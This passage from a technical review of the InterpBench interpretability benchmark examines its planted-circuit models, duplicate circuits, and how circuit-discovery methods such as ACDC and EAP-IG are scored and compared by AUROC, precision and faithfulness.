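| Position | set every third element to zero, double the first half of the sequence |
| Counting | how often each element occurs, multiply each element by the sequence length |
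| Comparison | how many elements are larger than this one, whether all elements are equal |
| Reordering | rotate the sequence to the left, swap neighbours, sort |

Many tasks belong to more than one group. For example, a sorting program compares every pair of numbers, counts how many are smaller than each one, and then moves each number to its place.

In a little over 40 of the 101 tasks, the output at each position depends only on the token there, so these tasks need no attention.

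### How InterpBench grew

InterpBench began with 17 public models, 16 main ones and the IOI model, and later added 69 more for a total of 86. Gupta and colleagues count 85 program-based models and one IOI model. Two groups that have since worked with the released models count 84 program-based models and two IOI models, because the IOI model also has a next-token version. The two counts can be reconciled if case 19, which appears in both of the paper's task lists, is a single model.

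Many of Gupta and colleagues' own tasks involve words, such as detecting spam keywords, abbreviating each word, or classifying tokens by their emojis. The tasks from TracrBench involve numbers. Judging by their descriptions, 41 of these 59 tasks apply a function to each number separately, a much higher share than in TracrBench itself.

Only cases 3, 4 and 39 have numerical answers, and all three compute fractions of tokens seen so far. Every other program-based model outputs a label from a fixed list, even when the task is to compute a cosine. The cosine model therefore only has to learn which label belongs to each of the few numbers it can receive, rather than approximate a curve.

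Only the IOI models have a task that comes from language. Their circuit has three heads, compared with 26 in the original IOI circuit. The duplicate token head outputs the position where a repeated token first appeared, or −1 if no token is repeated. The S-inhibition head copies the earlier token and passes it to the name mover head, which raises the logits of all other names.

### What the components do

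The labels that Khan and colleagues gave to the components of 84 InterpBench circuits show which operations the suite covers. They used five roles, each tied to RASP operations:

| Role | Component | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | changes the value at each position separately (Map) | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP | combines two or more variables at a position (SequenceMap) | 33 |
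| Indicator | MLP | tests the current token and outputs yes or no (Map) | 15 |
| Aggregator | head | summarises several positions, for example as a count or a fraction (Aggregate or SelectorWidth) | 32 |
| Router | head | copies a token from one position to another (Select and Aggregate) | 11 |

The circuits have 1.94 components on average and at most 10. The 84 circuits contain only 43 attention heads in total, so at least 41 circuits consist entirely of MLPs.

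Routers, which copy a token from one place to another, are especially rare, with only 11 in the whole collection. Such copying is central to circuits that researchers have found in language models, as with the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. InterpBench therefore provides much more evidence about whether a method can find an MLP than about whether it can find a head that copies.

### One circuit for dozens of tasks

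In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Learning on Graphs Conference, November 2026), Tan and colleagues checked how many of the circuits were distinct. They wanted to train a neural network on some of the known circuits and test it on others. If the same circuit appeared in both sets, the network could do well by memorizing it.

They therefore grouped models that matched on any of five checks. Three checks tested whether the programs were identical apart from names and constants, whether they had the same structure, and whether an automatic analysis could certify that they always behave identically. The other two tested whether the circuits matched exactly and whether they became identical when components with the same role were swapped.

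For the exact match, Tan and colleagues used circuits in which each head's query, key and value inputs are merged into one, the same form InterpBench uses for scoring.

Of the 84 program-based models in InterpBench, 48 have the same circuit as one of 8 others, so these 56 models cover at most 8 circuits. Without the 48 duplicates and the one defective model, InterpBench has at most 35 distinct circuits, not counting IOI.

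The main reason is probably the large number of tasks that ask for a function of each token alone. In RASP, each of these functions is a single Map, which Tracr compiles into one MLP that works as a lookup table. For the input tokens 1 to 4, the tables for three such tasks are:

| Token | Cube | Double | Is it prime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 64 | 8 | 0 |

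In each case, the MLP's first matrix detects which token is present and its second matrix writes the matching entry. Replacing the cube with a test for primes changes the entries, which are weights inside the MLP, but not where the MLP gets its input or sends its output. All three circuits therefore have the same two edges, from the input to the MLP and from the MLP to the output. These edges are also the ground truth for the trained models.

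Merging the head inputs can remove further differences. One program might use a variable to decide where a head attends, so the variable enters through the keys. Another might use it as the content the head moves, so it enters through the values. After merging, both programs have the same edge into the head.

Because of this repetition, a method's mean score over all 84 models mostly reflects how well it finds a few very simple circuits, and treating the scores as 84 independent results would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 16 main models may have a milder form of the problem, because at least seven of their tasks involve only a function of each token alone, such as classifying a word's length as odd or even.

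Models with the same circuit can still be useful, because training gives each one different weights. A reliable method should find the circuit in all of them, so if its scores varied widely between models, that would show it is sensitive to details of the weights. But this only tests consistency on one circuit, and gives little evidence about whether the method can find others.

### How large the models and circuits are

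InterpBench models are large enough to give circuit-finding methods many wrong edges to choose from. A model with two layers and four heads per layer has 110 edges when the three inputs of each head count separately:

- 12 edges run from the input to the heads in the first layer, which have three inputs each.
- 5 run to the first MLP, from the input and the four heads before it.
- 72 run to the heads in the second layer. These heads have 12 inputs in total, and each can receive information from six earlier nodes.
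- 10 run to the second MLP.
- 11 run to the output.

Merging each head's inputs reduces the total to 54. Counted the same way, a three-layer model has 262 edges and a seven-layer model has 1,520.

These are also the smallest, median and largest sizes among the 16 models that Tan and colleagues set aside for testing. They chose the 16 so that no two matched on any of the five checks. Fifteen of them come from InterpBench.

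| 16 test models | Smallest | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges in the whole model | 110 | 262 | 1,520 |
| Edges in the circuit | 2 | 18 | 66 |

The 25 models that they used for training are simpler. None has more than 262 edges, and their circuits have between 1 and 27.

These circuit sizes are from before merging, so the circuits are smaller when InterpBench scores them. After merging, the median circuit in the test set contains 5.7% of the model's edges, which would be about seven of the 118 edges in a three-layer model.

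For comparison, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 1,041 edges in the list Conmy and colleagues used, about 3% of the model's total. The share is similar, but GPT-2 small has more than 20 times as many edges as the largest of these models, and its IOI circuit is about 16 times as large as the largest circuit in the test set.

### An attempt to add 30 tasks

Tan and colleagues needed more variety, so they tried to plant the circuits of 30 TracrBench programs in new models with SIIT. They reloaded each trained model from its saved weights and compared its outputs with the program's on inputs it had not seen in training. Of the 30 candidates, 21 failed this check and one did not compile within the time limit. They kept the other eight.

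Five of the eight models belong to a related group whose circuits have only one to three edges, so the attempt added more simple circuits than complex ones.

SIIT might have planted some of the 21 circuits it failed on with different settings or more training, since Gupta and colleagues found that the best training settings vary between tasks. The failures may also explain why simple tasks are so common in InterpBench. A suite can include only models whose training succeeded, so if simple circuits are easier to plant, they will be overrepresented.

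### Tasks that a model can memorise

Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the early InterpBench tasks in 2024, when 17 models were public. They say in a footnote that some tasks don't work as intended and that some are "pure memorization". They considered cases 3, 4, 18, 19 and 21 the most robust.

Cases 34 and 37 are simpler than their descriptions suggest. Case 37 is described as reversing each word, apart from certain exceptions, and case 34 as calculating the ratio of vowels to consonants in each word. In both cases, each token is a whole word, so the model never receives the letters separately. It only has to learn which output goes with each word in its small vocabulary.

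In contrast, all five tasks that Anders and Garriga-Alonso recommend depend on other positions in the sequence:

| Case | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 | running fraction of "x" |
| 4 | fraction of opening minus fraction of closing parentheses |
| 18 | classify each token as rare, common or frequent |
| 19 | remove consecutive duplicates |
| 21 | extract the unique tokens |

A model could not solve these tasks with a table that has one entry per token. Whether "a" is a duplicate, for example, depends on the tokens before it.

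The recommendation is a brief judgment from people who had worked with the models, and it predates the 69 later models. It also seems to be about the tasks more than the trained circuits. Case 3 is on the list, although its accuracy fell to zero when Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside its circuit.

The circuit is still correct when a model memorises its task, because the MLP that stores the table does the task. Memorisation matters when someone uses the task's description to judge what a model has learned. In case 37, a method that finds a lookup table has described the model correctly, even though the task's name suggests an algorithm for reversing words.

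### What is missing

Each InterpBench model does only one task, and the components outside its circuit do little or nothing. In a language model, the components outside one circuit perform other tasks, which gives a circuit-finding method more ways to go wrong. The models in which Anders and Garriga-Alonso planted several circuits are closer to language models in this respect, but they aren't part of either suite.

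The suites also don't deliberately include redundancy like that of the backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Khan and colleagues mention that Llama-3-8B's circuit for adding three numbers also has redundant routes between heads. Some of that circuit's components seem important when researchers read predictions directly from their outputs, but intervening on them has little effect. InterpBench cannot show how well a method handles such circuits.

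Other gaps come from the limits of RASP and Tracr, such as the lack of attention heads that weight the selected positions unequally. Apart from the IOI models, nothing in the suites resembles predicting the next word of a text, recalling a fact or following grammar.

The circuits are defined in terms of whole heads and MLPs, so they don't specify variables inside a component. Gupta and colleagues suggest training future models with circuits made of smaller parts, such as particular directions within a head's output. Such models could be used to test methods that look for these variables.

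### What makes a case difficult

A case that is hard for a programmer may be easy for a circuit-finding method, and the other way round.

A RASP task is hard to program if it takes many operations to express. Thurnherr and Scheurer's sorting program uses seven functions in addition to the input tokens, because it has to make the numbers distinct, compare them, count, and move them. Their program for primes needs only a Map, which can contain mathematics of any complexity without making the RASP harder to write.

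Training depends on the choice of inputs as well as the program, as it did for Anders and Garriga-Alonso's task of checking whether parentheses balance. The form of the answer probably matters too. The program for the running fraction of "x" has only three lines, but its model needed by far the highest strictness weight of the 16 main models and still had the largest effect from a node outside the circuit. That model has to output a precise number, while most of the others only have to choose the right label.

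The difficulty of finding a circuit depends partly on how many edges a method must find and how many it must reject. The test for primes and doubling have identical circuits, so they are equally easy in this respect. But trained weights can make even a simple circuit hard to find. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, which removes edges one by one, on compiled and trained versions of their models. Both versions of a model have the same program, but ACDC found the edges at least as well in the compiled version in all but five cases.

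Case 33 checks whether a word's length is odd or even. Each output depends on a single token, so the circuit should be one of the simplest in the suite. Yet Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC, one of the best methods overall, did worse on this case than three of the four other methods they tested. They have not explained why.

The function inside an MLP matters again for methods that explain what components do. Khan and colleagues gave language model agents the correct circuit and asked them to run experiments, assign each component one of the five roles, and describe what it does. Agents built on four different models chose the right role for 67% to 79% of components. The roles are so unevenly distributed that calling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%, which makes the agents' scores less impressive.

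The written descriptions were harder for the agents, whose average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that recognises an MLP as a mapper still has to work out whether it computes a cosine or a cube, a difference that doesn't affect the score of a circuit-finding method.

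## How circuit-finding methods are scored and how well they do

The simplest way to use a suite is to run a circuit-finding method on each model and compare the edges it picks with those in the answer key. Gupta and colleagues did this for five methods in 2024, and two other groups made similar comparisons in 2026. ACDC and a gradient-based method called EAP-IG did well in every comparison that included them. The other methods' rankings varied between comparisons, in one case drastically, partly, it seems, because the comparisons scored lists of edges differently.

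### Five methods

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) tests edges one at a time, working from the output back towards the input. For each edge, it replaces the value the edge carries with the value from another input and measures how much further the model's output moves from the original. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge and continues with the smaller circuit. Each decision depends on the earlier ones, so ACDC must test the edges in order, with a new run of the model for each.

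Node Subnetwork Probing (node SP) looks for the whole circuit at once. It gives every node a mask, a number that says how far the node is switched on, and adjusts all the masks together by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay fixed. It minimises

(error in the output) + λ × (how much is switched on).

A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. Edge SP works the same way but has a mask for every edge, so it can keep one of a node's connections and drop another.

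Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates what ACDC measures. Suppose an edge carries the value a on the base input and a′ on another input, and L is the model's loss. The score of the edge is

(a′ − a) × (slope of L with respect to a).

When the edge carries a vector, the product becomes a dot product. One backward pass gives the slopes for every edge, so EAP can score all the edges after running the model only a few times.

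The estimate assumes the loss follows a straight line between a and a′, so it can be far off when the model gives its answer a probability near 1. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a is 10 on the base input and 0 on the other input. Replacing 10 with 0 lowers the probability from 0.99995 to 0.5 and raises the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) by 0.693. But the slope of the loss at a = 10 is only −0.000045, so EAP's estimate is −10 × −0.000045 = 0.00045, about 1,500 times too small.

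EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging the slope over several points between the two values. With ten evenly spaced points (0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5), the estimate in this example is 0.683, close to the true 0.693. Gupta and colleagues also used ten points. However, EAP-IG must compute gradients at every point instead of once.

### From edges to a curve

Each method has a setting that makes its circuit larger or smaller, so a fair comparison can't depend on one arbitrary choice of that setting. Gupta and colleagues varied the threshold for ACDC, the value of λ for the two kinds of SP, and the cut-off score for EAP and EAP-IG. For each resulting circuit they computed two rates:

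- The true positive rate is the share of the circuit's real edges that the method kept.
- The false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it kept.

The trained frac_prevs model, for example, has 54 edges, four of which are in the circuit. If a method keeps six edges and three of them belong to the circuit, its true positive rate is 3/4 and its false positive rate is 3/50.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every setting, from the empty circuit, where both rates are 0, to the whole model, where both are 1. The area under the curve is the edge AUROC. If the method ranks edges by score, this area is the chance that a random circuit edge scores above a random edge outside the circuit, with ties counting half. Conmy and colleagues used this measure.

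ACDC and SP don't produce a single ranking of edges. Each setting gives a new circuit, and an edge can in principle be missing from one circuit but present in a smaller one. For these methods, the area under the ROC curve is better understood as a summary of many circuits than as the probability of ranking two edges correctly.

### Merging queries, keys and values

All five methods can treat a head's query, key and value inputs as separate destinations for edges. Because SIIT doesn't control which of these inputs a trained head uses, Gupta and colleagues merge the three before scoring, both in the answer key and in the method's circuit. An edge from an MLP to a head counts as found if the method picked it for any of the three inputs. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan and colleagues extended this rule to scores by giving each merged edge the highest of its three scores. A false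 edge into a head therefore has three chances to get a high score, compared with one for a false edge into an MLP.

Node SP needs another conversion because it picks nodes rather than edges. Gupta and colleagues count an edge as found if node SP kept the nodes at both ends. This can lower its score even when it picks exactly the right nodes. The circuit of frac_prevs consists of the input, one MLP, one head and the output. Six edges can connect these four nodes, but the ground-truth circuit contains only four of them. The other two run directly from the input to the output and from the MLP to the output, and node SP cannot leave them out.

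### What a high AUROC can hide

Circuits are small compared with the models that contain them, and this makes AUROC generous. Imagine a model with 262 edges, 15 of which belong to the circuit. A method puts 12 false edges at the top of its ranking, then all 15 true ones, then the other 235 false ones. Every true edge outranks 235 of the 247 false edges, so the AUROC is

235 / 247 = 0.95.

Despite this excellent-looking result, even a researcher who knew the circuit had 15 edges and took the 15 top-ranked ones would get only three right. The first 12 would all be wrong.

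This happens because the false positive rate divides the number of mistakes by all 247 false edges. Twelve mistakes are a small share of 247, even though they are most of a 15-edge circuit.

Precision, the share of the chosen edges that are right, is a stricter measure. In the example it is 3/15, or 20%, for the top 15 edges. Recall, the share of the true edges that the method found, is also 20%, because the circuit has 15 edges as well. Average precision combines these into one number: it takes the precision at the place of each true edge in the ranking and averages the results. For the ranking above it is

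(1/13 + 2/14 + 3/15 + … + 15/27) / 15 = 0.37.

A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one would score roughly 0.06, the share of edges that belong to the circuit.

AUROC is also very coarse for the smallest circuits. If a circuit has only two edges and a method ranks one first and the other last, the method's AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, even though it found half of the circuit. Many InterpBench circuits are this small, so one badly ranked edge can lower a method's AUROC on that case from 1 to 0.5.

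### The 2024 comparison

Gupta and colleagues ran the five methods on the 16 main InterpBench models. The table combines their statistical tests with the published AUROC scores, which Tan and colleagues summarised in an earlier version of their paper.

| Method | Lowest AUROC | Median AUROC | Highest AUROC | p-value against ACDC | Effect size against ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.441 | 0.959 | 1.000 | – | – |
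| EAP-IG | 0.412 | 0.910 | 1.000 | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| Edge SP | 0.314 | 0.884 | 1.000 | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Node SP | 0.157 | 0.852 | 0.971 | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| EAP | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.990 | 0.00006 | 0.910 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. Gupta and colleagues counted anything below 0.05 as significant. ACDC did significantly better than node SP, edge SP and EAP, but not significantly better than EAP-IG. EAP-IG also did not differ significantly from edge SP (p = 0.31).

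The effect size, Â₁₂, is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score of the other method, so 0.5 means no difference. Gupta and colleagues call values above 0.71 large and values between 0.56 and 0.64 small. By these thresholds, ACDC's advantage over node SP and EAP was large, but its advantage over edge SP was below the range for a small effect. Their conclusion that ACDC is "substantially better" than both kinds of SP is therefore overstated for edge SP.

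The paper names the Mann–Whitney U-test, but its p-values probably come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which would explain how an effect of 0.541 can be significant with only 16 models. The Mann–Whitney test treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, and with 16 scores on each side it would give a p-value of about 0.7 for that effect. The signed-rank test compares two methods on the same model each time, and several of the published values match it exactly. If one method beats another on all 16 models, it gives 2/2¹⁶ ≈ 0.000031, the value the paper lists for edge SP against EAP.

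A paired test is sensible here because some models are much harder than others for every method. ACDC tended to do better than edge SP on the same model, but the difference was small compared with the differences between models. The paper compares ten pairs of methods, and the standard Bonferroni correction for this lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. After the correction, ACDC's advantage over edge SP is no longer significant, though its advantages over node SP and EAP still are.

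All these tests also treat the 16 models as separate pieces of evidence, although several of them share the same very simple circuit.

### A clearer answer than hand-found circuits gave

Even with these reservations, ACDC clearly beat node SP on InterpBench. Conmy and colleagues' earlier comparison, which relied mostly on hand-found circuits, had found ACDC and SP about level.

More surprisingly, EAP was by far the worst of the five methods on InterpBench. Syed, Rager and Conmy had introduced it in a 2023 paper called *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, where "automated circuit discovery" means ACDC.

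One possible reason for the difference is that InterpBench's circuits are known, so a method can't lose points for finding edges that people overlooked. Its models are also tiny, do only one task each, and were trained in an unusual way. A method could do badly on them because of that training and still work well on GPT-2.

### The small-gradient explanation

Gupta and colleagues suspected this. When they inspected the trained models by hand, they found very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until the models scored 100% on both IIA and SIIA. SP and EAP depend on gradients, whereas ACDC intervenes on the model directly.

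The explanation fits how they ran EAP. For categorical tasks they used cross-entropy loss, as in the example with a = 10. The slope of this loss with respect to the right answer's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. When the model is almost certain of the right answer, p is close to 1, so the slope at the base input is close to 0. EAP bases every estimate on this slope. EAP-IG also uses points where the model is less certain and the slope is larger, which would explain why it did well on the same models.

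Still, small gradients alone shouldn't ruin a ranking. If every score is a thousand times too small, the order of the edges stays the same, and so does the AUROC. The order changes only if the gradients shrink more for some edges than for others.

EAP's median AUROC of 0.000 suggests that something else went wrong as well. Random ranking should score about 0.5. A score of 0 would mean that practically every false edge ranked above every true one, which is as unlikely by chance as a perfect score. EAP scored 0 on at least half of the 16 models.

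The cut-offs may have been fixed numbers. If so, and if every edge score on a model fell below the lowest cut-off, EAP would return an empty circuit at every setting. The curve would then stay at its starting point, and the area under it would be 0 no matter how well EAP had ranked the edges. The published results don't show whether this happened, but it would explain how tiny gradients could lead to the impossible-looking scores.

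### The 2026 rerun

Tan and colleagues reran all five methods on the 16 models they had set aside for testing. These models are a better basis for comparing methods than the 16 main models used in the 2024 comparison, because no two of the test models have matching programs or circuits. Tan and colleagues also added two methods of their own, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL) and an adaptation of PGExplainer.

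The table shows AUROC over all cut-offs, average precision, and the precision and recall of circuits with no more edges than the true one. Average precision is a mean over the 16 models, and the last two columns are medians.

| Method | Median AUROC | Mean AUROC | Average precision | Precision at true size | Recall at true size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.956 | 0.581 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
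| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.615 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.896 | 0.487 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.914 | 0.489 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.553 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| Edge SP | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.509 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Node SP | 0.848 | 0.819 | 0.352 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

ACDC and EAP-IG again score highest, and the gap between them is too small to matter. ACDC has the higher AUROC and EAP-IG the higher average precision.

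The last two columns show a weakness in even the best methods. Their median AUROC is nearly 0.98, but when limited to the number of edges in the true circuit, they typically find less than 60% of it. This is a milder form of the problem in the invented example. The test is also generous because it gives the methods the circuit's true size, which nobody knows in an ordinary model.

Someone who wants the whole circuit has to accept many false edges. When EAP-IG kept 5% of a model's edges, its median recall was 93% and its median precision was 48%. At 10%, it typically found every true edge, but its precision was 29%. ACDC had slightly higher precision at that size (34%) and slightly lower recall (98%).

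### How the choice of cut-offs changes the order

Tan and colleagues used a different version of AUROC for their main comparison. They measured each method at only ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joined the points with straight lines. By this measure, EAP-IG had the highest median, ahead of ACDC.

Ten circuit sizes are few for such small models. The smallest test models have 110 edges before merging, so the three smallest sizes (0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% of edges) keep less than one edge. For nearly all methods, median precision and recall were 0 at these sizes, so the curve effectively begins at 1% or 2%.

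This probably affects ACDC more than the other methods. EAP-IG scores every edge, so it can return a circuit of any size. With ACDC, the user chooses a threshold and the algorithm determines the size, and a small change in the threshold can take the circuit from far too small to far too large. For circuits containing 2% of the edges, ACDC's median recall was only 10%, compared with 50% for EAP-IG. At 10% of the edges, the two were nearly equal.

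PGExplainer's median AUROC changed in the other direction, falling from 0.950 with ten sizes to 0.887 with all cut-offs. Two studies that both report "edge AUROC" on InterpBench may therefore not be comparable, even if they use the same models.

### Why plain EAP recovered

The most striking change since 2024 is EAP's median, which went from 0.000 to 0.960.

If fixed cut-offs caused the zeros, the rerun would have removed the problem without any improvement in the method itself. Keeping a certain share of the edges, or trying each observed score as a cut-off, depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

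Differences between the two sets of 16 models may also have contributed. Gupta and colleagues trained the later InterpBench models with another version of SIIT that could stop at 99.9% instead of 100%, and a model with slightly less confident outputs has larger gradients. But this alone probably would not raise a median from 0 to 0.96, so the scoring seems the more likely cause.

The original explanation may still be partly right. In Tan and colleagues' rerun, EAP's mean AUROC was 0.896, well below its median, and its average precision was lower than EAP-IG's (0.487 against 0.615). EAP therefore does as well as the best methods on most models but fails badly on a few. A misleading slope at the base input in those few models would produce this pattern, and EAP-IG was designed to correct that fault.

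The 2024 assessment of plain EAP is out of date, but EAP-IG is still the safer choice when the extra computation is feasible.

### Learning to find circuits from the answer keys

GCL learns from models with known circuits, whereas the methods above start from scratch on every model. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which takes a graph as its input, on 25 such models and then used it to score the edges of the 16 test models. This kind of training is possible only because the suites supply many known circuits.

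For each edge, the network receives six pieces of information, including the sending component's output on two different inputs, what the edge delivers to the receiving component on each, and the gradients there. Connected edges can also exchange information through message passing, so an edge's score can depend on neighbouring edges.

Tan and colleagues argue that this is necessary because edges interact. If δ₁ is the change in the loss from replacing one edge's value, δ₂ the change from replacing another's, and δ₁₂ the change from replacing both, the interaction is

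I = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂.

Suppose two edges bring the values u and v to a component, and the loss is their product, u × v. Both u and v are 1 on the base input and 0 on the other input. Replacing either or both lowers the loss from 1 to 0, so each δ is −1, and the interaction is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. EAP adds up separate estimates, so it would predict a total change of −2 for the pair.

For two edges that enter the same component, Tan and colleagues proved that small changes m₁ and m₂ have an interaction of approximately

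I ≈ m₁ᵀ Q m₂,

where Q contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the component's input. In the example, this formula also gives 1. EAP uses only first derivatives, so it has no such term. EAP-IG takes account of curvature but still divides the effect among single edges.

There is moderate evidence that message passing helps. With ten circuit sizes, removing all message passing from the version of GCL that cross-validation selected out of 46 lowered the median AUROC from 0.946 to 0.926. With all cut-offs, cross-validation selected a different version, and removing message passing lowered its median from 0.945 to 0.858. But Tan and colleagues tried four kinds of graph network in the same arrangement, and for one of them the median was 0.921 with or without message passing.

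GCL is the clearest example of why AUROC alone is not enough. Its AUROC is close to that of the best methods, but at the true circuit size it typically finds 46% of the edges, while ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG find between 56% and 59%. Tan and colleagues present GCL as a first demonstration and don't claim that it is the strongest method. A network trained on these answer keys might learn what circuits from RASP programs usually look like, which would help only on InterpBench.

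PGExplainer, which was originally designed to explain the predictions of graph neural networks, doesn't need answer keys. In the version adapted for transformers, a small MLP uses the model's weights to score every edge. The scores determine which edges stay on in a trial run, and training adjusts the MLP until the model gives its normal output with only those edges. Edge SP is similar, but it adjusts each mask directly instead of using one network to produce them all. In the rerun, PGExplainer tied with edge SP on precision at the true circuit size and did somewhat better on the other four measures in the table.

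### A ranking by behaviour

Tan and colleagues also scored the methods without the answer keys, using circuit-model distance (CMD) from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a 2025 benchmark that covers language models as well as small ones. CMD is the average gap between the circuit's behavior and the whole model's behavior across circuits of different sizes, so lower scores are better.

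| Method | CMD |
|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.043 |
| Edge SP | 0.047 |
| EAP-IG | 0.054 |
| PGExplainer | 0.105 |
| Node SP | 0.138 |
| EAP | 0.168 |
| GCL | 0.179 |

Edge SP ranks second on this measure, up from second-last by AUROC, while EAP and GCL drop to the bottom. Edge SP has an advantage here because its training directly rewards circuits that reproduce the model's output. EAP's poor average again seems to come from a few bad cases. ACDC and EAP-IG are the only methods near the top on both measures, which is better evidence for them than either ranking alone.

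### Counting the wrong edges

A researcher ultimately needs one circuit rather than a curve. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared methods by having each return one circuit per model and counting the true edges it missed plus the false edges it added.

Their own method, CircuitLasso, differs from the others because it never intervenes on the model and computes no gradients. It records the activations of all components on many inputs, and then uses regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components. If X contains the activations and A the strengths of the connections, it minimises

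‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of all connections, which pushes weak ones to exactly zero. The remaining connections are the circuit.

This makes the method fast, averaging 16 seconds per model, compared with 34 for EAP and 49 for EAP-IG. But regression can't distinguish influence from correlation. Two components that both depend on the same input token may predict each other well even if neither uses the other's output. Yin and colleagues accept this and describe the result as a simplified map of dependencies, not a measurement of causal effects.

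The table gives the average errors per model on the 16 main InterpBench cases. For comparison, the last row shows how a method would do if it returned no edges.

| Method | False edges added | True edges missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.54 | 1.65 | 2.19 |
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 2.34 |
| EAP | 0.85 | 2.23 | 3.08 |
| No edges | 0 | 3.31 | 3.31 |

CircuitLasso made the same number of errors as EAP-IG on 11 of the 16 models and at most one more on each of the others. Yin and colleagues therefore describe the two as comparable in accuracy, but avoid calling this a statistical result. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso was slightly more accurate but took 3.7 times as long.

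As the last row shows, the average circuit in this set has only 3.31 edges after merging, so a method can't make many errors by missing edges. EAP made barely fewer errors than a method that finds no edges would. EAP-IG and CircuitLasso did better but still missed about half of all true edges.

Missed edges made up 72% of the errors for EAP, 75% for EAP-IG and 81% for CircuitLasso. Yin and colleagues consider false edges usually the bigger problem in practice, but that depends on the purpose. A false edge wastes some of a researcher's time, while a missed edge would mislead someone who wants to be sure that a model doesn't use a certain component.

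The high share of missed edges is compatible with the high AUROC scores for EAP-IG because AUROC measures only whether the true edges are near the top of the ranking. The error count also depends on where the method cuts off the ranking. If it ranks the two edges of a circuit first and second but keeps only the first, its AUROC is perfect even though it misses half of the circuit.

Something like this may have happened often. Nine of the 16 circuits have only two edges, and on each of them EAP-IG kept one true edge, missed the other and added no false ones. These identical results suggest a common cause. The procedure may have treated edges at the input or the output differently from the answer key, or the cut-off may have been too strict. If the cut-off was too strict, loosening it could improve the count considerably.

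On the larger circuits, the methods fail in ways that a different cut-off might not fix. Case 13, which classifies the trend of a series of numbers, has a circuit of three edges. EAP, EAP-IG and CircuitLasso each missed all three and added two false ones. Case 21, which extracts the unique tokens from a string, has eight edges. EAP made 13 errors there, and EAP-IG and CircuitLasso made 11 each, whereas returning no edges would have produced eight.

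## Using known circuits to test evaluation measures

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for an ordinary language model, and suggests measures such as faithfulness instead. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) calls faithfulness a widely used measure and defines it as how much of the full model's response to a changed input the circuit reproduces, so the full model scores 1.

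A good score is weak evidence by itself. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of 75 circuits did better than 100 random sets of edges of the same size, but two quite different circuits can both pass that test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that, in early experiments, activation patching made good scores much easier to get but led to unsatisfying circuits.

Gupta and colleagues point out that a measure for evaluating circuits is valid only if it separates true circuits from false ones. When the true circuit is known, a simple test is to damage the circuit and see whether the measure gives it a lower score.

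### The right circuit depends on the intervention

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) first showed how much a circuit's faithfulness score depends on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues had reported that their IOI circuit keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's logit gap. Replacing edges instead of nodes raised this figure substantially, while replacing values at every token position lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%.

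They then used two Tracr models, including frac_prevs, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its attention head reads only position information from the input. Each position is encoded the same way on every input, so an interchange intervention on the edge from the input to the head changes nothing, and the circuit needs only three edges. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so the circuit then needs all four edges.

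Conmy and colleagues used the four-edge version as the answer key while searching with interchange interventions, so their methods lost points for an edge they could not detect. When Miller and colleagues used the edges that matter under interchange interventions as the key, all three methods they tested recovered both circuits perfectly. InterpBench's key for frac_prevs also has four edges. If the trained head takes only positions from the input, methods that use interchange interventions are unfairly penalized there too.

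### Rival circuits of equal size

Geng and colleagues asked in October 2026 whether the worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness. They tested this on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks in pretrained language models. Three tasks use GPT-2 small: IOI, completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one, and forming acronyms. The fourth, completing Python documentation, uses a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs.

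For each task, they started from a reference circuit, which was the planted circuit in InterpBench and a published one in the language models. They made rival circuits of the same size by removing some of the reference circuit's components at random and adding the same number from outside it. (The components were edges, except in the acronym task, where they were heads.) They replaced one component, or 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of them, usually making 30 rivals at each level. Most tasks therefore had 180 rivals, which form 16,110 pairs.

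Each circuit S received two scores:

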